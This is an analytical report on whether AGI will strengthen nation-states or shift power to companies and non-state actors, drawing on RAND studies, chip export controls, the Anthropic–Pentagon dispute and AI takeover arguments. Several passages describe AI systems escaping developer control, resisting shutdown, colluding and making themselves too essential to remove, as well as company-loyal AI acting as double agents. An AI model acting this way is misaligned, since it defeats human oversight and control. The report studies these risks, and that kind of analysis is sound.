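# Will AGI strengthen nation-states, or shift power toward corporations and non-state actors?

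## The question and RAND's analyses of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Analysts disagree about who would hold power once it exists. Some expect nation-states to grow stronger, because AGI would help governments with surveillance, policing and war. Others expect power to pass to frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models. Still others fear that dangerous abilities will spread to non-state actors. Companies are technically non-state actors too, but a company with its own data centers has little in common with a terrorist cell, so this report uses the term only for small groups and individuals.

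Writers define AGI differently. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, define it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use a lower threshold, "Expert AGI", which is a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "potentially unknowable". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in every field. Many people in the industry expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves by doing AI research. That would leave governments very little time to adapt.

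Power is relative, and arguments about AGI can shift between four comparisons. One state may gain power relative to another, as the United States might over China. A state may gain or lose power relative to the companies that build AGI, or to small groups that use it. And a government may gain power over its own citizens, whose labor, taxes and votes now give them some influence over it. A state could gain in one comparison while losing in another. For example, a government could use AGI to track every dissident in the country while renting the model from a company it couldn't replace. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions (to tax, police and defend, for example), could rise in a country that was losing power to other states.

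### Mitre and Predd's five problems

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization that has long worked on defense, started an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. In February 2025, two of its researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, published a paper on five "hard national security problems" that AGI would present, and Mitre testified about them to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity the next month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the U.S. government would do if a leading AI lab announced that its forthcoming model could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. So much skilled labor could upset the offense-defense balance in cyberspace, which is whether technology makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend.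 In this example, a private lab owns the programmers, and the government learns of them from an announcement. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre said one of the challenges is that the government is not the one developing the technology.

The first item on the list is wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, such as software so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy defenses that a single cyber strike leaves the victim unable to strike back. The first state to get it would gain power, and its rivals would lose the threat of retaliation on which deterrence rests. A lot depends on how suddenly the capability arrives, because a rival that can see it coming has a reason to act before the weapon is ready.

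The second problem, systemic shifts in power, would develop more slowly. AGI could shift the military advantage between hiding and finding, between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones, or between centralized and decentralized command. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation to argue that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. The winners would then be the states whose armed forces and agencies can reorganize around AGI, which may not be the states whose companies built it. This argument is in some tension with the wonder weapon problem, in which the advantage goes to whoever gets the weapon first.

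States as a group lose power if AGI enables nonexperts to build weapons of mass destruction. Mitre pictures AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains the specific steps toward a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware, and puts them in context for an untrained person. Individuals and small groups would gain the power to threaten governments and everyone else. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, but expects AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to take over some of the practical work.

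In the fourth problem, artificial entities, power shifts to AGI itself. An AGI skilled at programming might escape its developers' control, spread through computer networks and act independently in world affairs. If it were misaligned, meaning it operated in ways its designers did not intend, it might resist attempts to turn it off. Governments, companies and citizens would all lose control to it, though not necessarily equally.

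The last problem is instability. The race to build AGI could do harm even if nobody ever succeeded. As nations and companies compete, each government has to guess its rivals' progress and intentions, and a wrong guess could set off a preemptive attack or an arms buildup. Mitre thinks perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. It is hard to say who would gain from this instability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) responds to the danger by arguing that the United States should put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race, partly by building the capacity to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.

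The list covers the four comparisons unevenly. Wonder weapons and systemic shifts concern which state becomes most powerful, while empowered nonexperts weaken all states at once. None of the problems ends with a company gaining the most power, although companies race alongside nations in Mitre's account of instability. The list also omits governments that use AGI against their own people. These omissions are natural in testimony to senators about national security, but they leave much of the question open.

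Progress on one of the five problems may make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk summarized in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, keeping the most capable models in very few hands would deny them to would-be bomb makers, but it would also give their holders the lead that a rival state might go to war to prevent.

### Eight futures

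In July 2025 Pavel and colleagues, also at RAND, published a study of how AGI might rearrange the world order. They assumed that AGI is possible and would be transformative, reviewed the literature, sketched some futures and tested the sketches in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, among them former policymakers. One early sketch was a "neomedieval" world of weakened states in which non-state actors harness AGI. The interviewees disliked treating the outcome as a matter of the United States "winning" or "losing", and the researchers revised the set to allow for messier endings. They ended up crossing two patterns of development with four outcomes:

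| | The United States gains | U.S. adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to build, and export controls on advanced chips fail. Developers release very powerful systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, or thieves steal the parameters. Companies automate work as fast as they can, criminals mount sophisticated cyberattacks, hostile states grow bolder, and some reckless developers train superintelligence. Governments weaken because they run short of resources to deal with all of these problems at once. Pavel and colleagues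 compare the situation to the 1960s, when U.S. officials thought that many more countries might soon build nuclear weapons. The comparison is less gloomy than it looks, since far fewer countries built them than those officials feared.

The New '90s requires nearly the opposite conditions. Compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI) stays scarce enough for the United States to control. Foreign developers trail by more than a year in creating AGI and by several years in putting it to use. American companies build the technology in an unusually close partnership with their government, which decides to control development directly because AI proves much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. The same kind of danger wears governments down in The Wild Frontier. The New '90s also requires that the AGI stay under human control, that policymakers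 manage the social disruption, and that the technology not undermine the state's legitimacy. Pavel and colleagues admit that this scenario has weaker historical analogies than some of the others.

In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China comes out ahead, largely through its hold on its own population. Automated surveillance lets the government repress dissidents selectively and with near-perfect accuracy, and loyal machines replace low-skilled workers. China sells surveillance technology and shares compute across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while the United States is occupied with unemployment, disinformation and unrest at home. AGI might also ease what political economists call the dictator's dilemma, in which an autocrat decides badly because subordinates say what the autocrat wants to hear. Pavel and colleagues reason that an AGI adviser, "inherently loyal and presumably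 truthful", would not have this fault. This presumes a lot, since their AGI Coup scenario starts from AI systems that are neither loyal nor truthful.

The two rows of the table differ in what Pavel and colleagues call centralization, which they treat as "perhaps the most crucial factor" in how AGI would rearrange power. They reason that only established powers and the richest companies can build AGI if it takes enormous resources, but that many others can if it becomes cheap. The number of builders affects how far the technology spreads, because a trained model is mostly software that its owner can copy and upload, and more owners will have more varied motives. Many interviewees thought that a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern. Centralization also interested the researchers because governments can influence it through export controls, the way they divide research money,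 rules about who may develop AI, and international agreements.

Centralization alone does not show who will win, however, because each row of the table contains all four outcomes. Pavel and colleagues note that rival governments' decisions also help determine how concentrated development becomes. The phrase "one actor" is also ambiguous. In The New '90s it means one country with several companies inside it, but The AGI Coup, in the same row, has a few well-resourced companies racing one another. The phrase therefore blurs the distinction between states and companies, which matters for judging which of them gains power.

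Mushroom Cloud Computing, in the last column, illustrates Mitre's point about problems that aggravate each other. In it, the United States pulls ahead and denies China advanced semiconductors. China's leaders fear economic strangulation and a permanent loss of position, much as Japan's did before Pearl Harbor, and consider radical action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues observe that if AGI spread among many actors instead, this war would probably not happen, but other threats would replace it.

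The researchers looked for the futures with the largest impact, including unlikely ones, and say that their eight scenarios are neither predictions nor exhaustive. Any of the underlying assumptions may prove false. The researchers also interviewed mainly AI experts, whose technical interests and blind spots may have shaped the scenarios. The 26 interviews are therefore better evidence of what informed people worried about in 2025 than of what will happen.

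None of the eight futures ends with a company in charge. Companies do most of the development in several of them, and in The AGI Coup a handful of firms dominate the market, but they deploy their systems hastily and lose control. The AI systems coordinate with one another, make themselves too essential to switch off, and rule. The interviewers did ask what would follow if private firms led development and the U.S. government struggled to understand or influence it, and many interviewees worried about AGI in mainly private hands, so the omission probably comes from the design of the table, which measures success by what happens to the United States and its adversaries. A company that overtook both would belong in the column where both lose power, but the two entries in that column are chaos and rogue AI.

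In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, current and former officials and analysts role-play the U.S. government's response to an AI crisis. The results suggest how dependent on companies a government might feel. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Players' choice of response depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, and they expected to need AI labs' expertise and manufacturers' help to shut systems down. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs in which a U.S. company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

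### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues focus on the relationship between a state and its own citizens, which Mitre leaves out and Pavel and colleagues discuss mostly through the example of China. They borrow a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which free societies survive only in a narrow corridor where the state and society are about equally strong. A state too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign power, and one strong enough to suppress society is a "despotic Leviathan". The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to expand their power, and because new technology can shift the balance between them from outside.

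Bullock and colleagues use industrialization as one of their precedents. Factory employment made mass movements more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against autocratic elites and so favored democracy. Democratic governments also had to adapt to stay in the corridor, by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. If that account is right, liberty has depended partly on the kind of work an economy needs people to do. AGI that did this work could remove one of liberty's supports, although the effect would depend on what other means of pressure citizens kept.

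AGI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. As capable systems spread, individuals and organizations outside government might do more of what people now need the state for. Bullock and colleagues imagine "AI-native" organizations that coordinate hundreds or thousands of AI agents and outcompete traditional hierarchies. They also imagine agents that negotiate and enforce private bargains over problems, such as pollution, that today call for blunt regulation. Some of this would be welcome, but a government that could neither match nor control such organizations would lose authority even if nobody attacked it. The argument counts citizens and companies together as everyone outside government, so an absent state might leave citizens freer or under the power of a few very large companies.

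AGI could lead to despotism by increasing what the anthropologist James C. Scott called legibility, or how easily a state can observe its society. A government can regulate only what it can measure, which is why states keep registers of births and deaths and demand financial reports. AGI could read vast streams of data as they arrive and make a whole society legible to its rulers, down to the movements of individuals. But state capacity also depends on acting on that information. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a government fraud-detection system that correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

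## The case that states will gain power

The most concrete argument that AGI will strengthen states starts from chips. Chips are physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than ideas, which researchers take with them when they change jobs, or software, which anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make chips a good point of control. They are detectable, since large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. They are excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep them from someone, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models. They are quantifiable, so a regulator can write a number into a rule and check it. Finally, their production depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips,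 TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced ones require.

The paper argues that a government with leverage over this supply chain can see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Scholars call this compute governance. Only a few governments have this leverage, and the United States has by far the most. For a country that neither designs nor makes advanced chips, compute governance mostly means that another state decides how much AI it gets.

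### Chip controls in practice

The U.S. Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have been able to get around the restrictions by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A range that wide suggests that chips are much easier to detect in a big data center than in transit. By renting, a Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without owning or importing any.

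A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets the renting of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

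A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. That would be a large effect for one regulation, but the forecast came from unnamed people and assumed a complete cutoff that had not happened.

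According to the same report, another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already behind schedule on a flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The new rule could delay the model further, into 2027. American companies were therefore helping to hold China back before their government's rule took effect. Z.AI also released a model a quarter the size of the delayed one, which it said performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips, a fixed threshold will restrain them less each year. Chip controls also cannot take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

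Chip controls thus give one state a real advantage over another, though it has to keep fixing them. They are weaker evidence that the state controls its own companies. The case for that kind of control depends on Washington doing something more ambitious than licensing exports.

### "The Project" and the threat of sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the U.S. government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that superintelligence would decide military competition, that startups could not protect it from Chinese spies, and that no government would let a chief executive command such a weapon. Aschenbrenner expected officials to ignore the matter until the evidence became frightening and then move very fast, as they did when COVID-19 spread in early 2020. He thought the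 government need not nationalize the labs and might instead work with them as the Pentagon does with Lockheed Martin. The labs would agree, more or less voluntarily, to put their core researchers in a secure facility under a government chain of command.

Aschenbrenner's prediction had not come true as of December 2026, but his dates have not passed, so it still could. A congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program for AGI in November 2024. The closest thing that followed was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered a year later. It applies AI to the Energy Department's scientific data and leaves frontier models to the companies. So far, the prediction has been more accurate about the government's motive than about how it would act. The Pentagon did come to regard a frontier model as something no company should be able to withhold from it, but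 when one company set conditions, the government excluded it from the supply chain instead of taking it over.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that any state could complete such a project in peace. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would sabotage the project first, through covert cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme, physical strikes on data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If they are right, governments become central again, because companies cannot deter military attacks. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, raise the main objection: deterrence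 needs a threshold both sides can recognize. A nuclear launch is obvious, but nobody knows what level of AI progress should trigger an attack, and rivals may not be able to observe that progress. A state might therefore strike too early, or too late to matter. Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend making data centers more transparent and clearly communicating the steps of escalation, which would help but require rivals to cooperate.

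### Would AI make autocracies better informed?

Another version of the case is that authoritarian states in particular will gain power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that democracies beat dictatorships in the twentieth century largely because they were better at processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a Soviet planner who tried to collect everything in one place could not make sense of it quickly enough. Harari thinks AI removes that handicap and may even turn centralization into an advantage, because machine learning improves with more data. A government that ordered every citizen to hand over DNA and medical records could train better medical algorithms than one that respected privacy. RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario relies on a similar idea.

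*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) replies that autocrats have trouble getting honest information, not just processing it. Democracies learn of their mistakes through elections, protests and a free press. Autocracies suppress these signals and then train their algorithms on what is left. People who fear the state hide what they think, local officials report what their superiors want to hear, and censors remove what criticism remains. An algorithm trained on such data repeats the regime's assumptions while appearing objective. If leaders already believe that an ethnic minority is dangerous, for example, they will watch it more closely, find more "suspicious" behavior and take this as confirmation. The paper cites research by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who trained language models on two Chinese-language encyclopedias. The model trained on the censored encyclopedia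 tended to associate "democracy" with chaos, while the model trained on Chinese Wikipedia associated it with more positive words.

The two sides are partly talking about different abilities, staying in power and governing well. An autocrat may use AI to find and stop protesters without learning why they are angry. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This supports the expectation that AI helps autocrats stay in power, but it does not show that they govern better. A government that has silenced its protesters has also lost a source of information about its mistakes. Harari later warned, in *Nexus* (2024), that an AI system could also manipulate one powerful and paranoid ruler more easily than a divided government.

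A defender of Harari's original view could answer that a regime can censor the public's chatbot while giving its officials an uncensored one. That would fix the encyclopedia problem, but the officials' chatbot would still be using data that frightened people had already falsified.

China's treatment of its AI companies is the best available evidence of what such a state can do. In November 2020, financial regulators stopped the public listing of Jack Ma's payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start, after he criticized them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. No Chinese frontier AI company has publicly refused the government anything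 comparable to what Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

Obeying the government can also set an AI company back. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, then China's best-known AI developer, to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of Nvidia's. Training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for that stage, and the model was late. This looks like the kind of error that Farrell and his coauthors describe, in which a government acts on what it would like to be true, although officials may have knowingly accepted a delay to make China less dependent on American chips. Moonshot's troubles point to a different limit, since Beijing could order the company to do almost anything, but Moonshot could not train a frontier model without enough chips. The Chinese state is much stronger than its AI companies, but this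 has not yet made it stronger than the United States.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American counterpart to China's control of its companies is a dispute over two contract clauses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

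In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger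 and the second treats it as indispensable.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic won in California on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, denied it due process and exceeded the statute at issue in that case. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. It had suggested that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was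 that the Pentagon did not trust a company that criticized it. Lin found even this hard to believe, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government was by then discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check." The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

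In a filing summarized in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government replied that the designation under the other statute was a separate action that the California ruling did not affect. Challenges under that statute, a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court had declined to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict. On September 25 it ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

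On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the government has lost the broad ban but can still exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

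Even the narrower exclusion can seriously hurt a company. Anthropic told the appeals court that the government's actions put contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars at risk, and other companies have presumably noticed. But the Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions and did not get it. Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel Anthropic, so nobody knows whether the Defense Production Act would allow it. He could also do without Claude because, as he told Amodei, the Pentagon had many other vendors. If a single company reached AGI well ahead of the rest, excluding it would hurt the government more than the company, and compulsion would be the only threat left. Anthropic's main protection was a judge, and the American state is weaker than China's in this respect because one branch of it can restrain another.

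Company leaders often say they want democratic governments to lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed giving the U.S. government the power to block risky training runs, and OpenAI has promoted American-led "democratic AI" as the alternative to an authoritarian version. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that earlier essays by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman made their own companies seem indispensable to a good future.

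### Powers on paper

Few people on either side doubt that a large state could control AGI companies if it used all of its legal and physical power. It can license their chips, seize their buildings and jail their executives. They disagree about whether officials would know how to use these powers and act in time.

The chip rule is evidence for both answers. Once Washington had decided to act, the rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department filed it, without a new law from Congress. But the department had asked for public comment on the rental problem in October 2023, and its actions in the three years between could reasonably have left companies unsure what the policy was. It issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and in January 2026 eased the rules for selling some advanced chips to China itself, as Baker McKenzie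 describes. In May 2026 it had to remind exporters that a license requirement from 2023 still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, Quartz (2026) reported.

According to the export bureau's own announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. The White House may have been giving the problem the priority it deserved, but it may also have bypassed the officials who know most about export controls. The Pentagon's four-page memorandum raises a similar doubt, because a department with a strong case and the staff to make it would presumably have written more.

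Aschenbrenner argues that governments look incompetent until an emergency and then mobilize, and the history of wars and pandemics partly supports this. That history also suggests that mobilization takes months or years, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that long. Much would then depend on what officials had already prepared, including whether they had staff who could evaluate a frontier model without relying on the company that built it.

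## The case that power will pass to AI companies

A government that cannot evaluate a frontier model has to take the company's word for what the model can do. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) makes that dependence central to its argument about who will hold power. It describes a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have the kind of power over their own domains that only nation-states used to have. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who runs a political-risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman led the startup Inflection AI at the time and now heads AI at Microsoft.

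Bremmer and Suleyman argue that outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them, and where and for what purposes. The companies guard their compute and algorithms, so hardly anyone else understands what they are building. Lawmakers cannot catch up at their usual pace. The European Union took a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies such as social media, and AI changes faster. The US and Chinese governments are also reluctant to slow their companies down, because each fears the other's lead more than AI's effect on its own authority. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that, except in China, which has already built its technology companies into the state, private decisions will largely set AI's course for at least the next few years, whatever officials in Washington or Brussels do.

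"Whatever officials do" was too strong, since chip controls have affected what Chinese developers can train. Calling the companies sovereign is also an overstatement, because a sovereign can enforce its rules, and Anthropic could not even see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The claim about knowledge has held up better than these two.

### From rivalry to fusion

Bremmer had originally asked whether companies would displace governments or governments would reassert control, but in 2025 he revised the argument because he had come to think that both had happened. His summary, GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, starts with Ukraine. When Russia invaded in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Months later Ukraine asked Musk to extend the coverage to Crimea for a submarine drone attack on Russian ships. He refused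 because he feared escalation, so a private citizen made a wartime decision that would normally belong to a president or a defense minister.

But governments were also regaining power through export bans, industrial policy and, in China, a crackdown on the technology sector. Companies that depended on open world markets, such as Apple and Tesla, suffered, while those with close ties to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, prospered. Bremmer thinks some technology leaders concluded that they could not build AI on the largest scale without state support, so they tried to capture the state instead of escaping it. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win in 2024 and received sweeping authority over the federal workforce. Bremmer fears a merger of state and company power that serves a narrow elite, and he expects American and Chinese citizens to end up with similarly little say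 under different rulers.

Musk's authority was fragile. He left the government at the end of May 2025, soon after Bremmer's article appeared, and within days Trump was threatening to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. A company leader has captured little power if it depends on one politician's favor. Still, the revision corrects a weakness in the earlier argument, which assumed that a company can gain power only by taking it from a state. A defense ministry and its AI supplier can both grow stronger from the same contract, at the expense of citizens or other countries.

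### How a lead of months could grow

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and risk, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a company could overpower a state outright. She starts from the claim that people will need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and patch security holes before attackers find them. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and armies against other armies' drones. This defense works as long as the defenders' AI is roughly as good as the attackers'.

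Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but an intelligence explosion could make a lead of a few months matter much more. Suppose one company is three months ahead when AI makes research ten times faster. Its rival still reaches every milestone three months late, but in those three months the leader makes thirty months of progress at the old pace. The gap would grow further if research kept accelerating. For example, if research started at the old pace and doubled in speed every month, then after half a year the leader would be ahead by about 81 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly seven years. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how a company could pull far ahead even if its rivals made no mistakes.

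If the gap became large enough, no other AI system could defend against the leader's. Cotra's example is that we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." The leading company could then gain power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the military, which would come to depend on it completely. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use an enormous workforce of superintelligent systems to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra calls the second way plausible and says both depend heavily on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research.

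For a lead in AI to give a company this power, several other conditions must hold. The company must have enough chips to run its experiments, since researchers who think ten times faster gain less if they have to wait for data centers. Its methods must not reach rivals through spies, leaks or departing staff. Its AI must obey it, or the AI will hold the power instead. The company must also turn software into physical force, which takes factories, materials and testing, much of it where officials can see it.

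The leader would also have less time than the arithmetic implies. If progress slows because the technology approaches a limit, a rival three months behind catches up about three months later. The leader would therefore have to make its advantage permanent during the explosion, for instance by disabling its rivals or making itself too essential to remove. Open-weight models could help the defenders only if those models were not too far behind the leader's.

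Regulators might try to keep several companies' AI at a similar level, but Cotra points out that a tight race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. She prefers two other rules. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody else falls far behind. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. An outside party would need to check compliance with both rules.

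### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a capability that a government would very much want to have first. They said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist attacks by quantum computers.

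The AI companies had told the US government first and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public first heard about the discoveries from the government. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. According to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026), the agency said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems.

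The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and kept their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Neither they nor the government named the standards affected. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that nobody has said whether the discoveries break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them, and that alarming rumors about banks and the internet spread in the absence of that information.

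Intelligence agencies used to be ahead in this field. The NSA knew in the 1970s about differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking technique that academics published only around 1990. This time the companies informed the agency. The NSA may already have known about the weakness and kept it secret, since it would still have wanted a faster switch once two companies had found it. But if the findings were new to the NSA, it learned how secure American networks were only because a private company chose to share what an unreleased model had done.

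The companies shared it promptly, though their statement cites no law that required them to and they could have kept quiet for a while. By contrast, Anthropic published its recent papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. So a company was deciding which mathematical discoveries the world would see, but it made the more sensitive decision with officials. This looks more like the partnership in Bremmer's revision than like a company ruling its own domain. Other governments that use the same cryptography had to depend on Washington or the companies for any details.

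The two companies made their discoveries separately and within months of each other, which fits Cotra's description of a close race. This also limits what either could have gained by secrecy, because a third lab will probably find a weakness that two others could find. The companies made the same point when they argued against restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI companies, saying that American labs are not the only ones. They may well be right, though the restrictions would apply to them.

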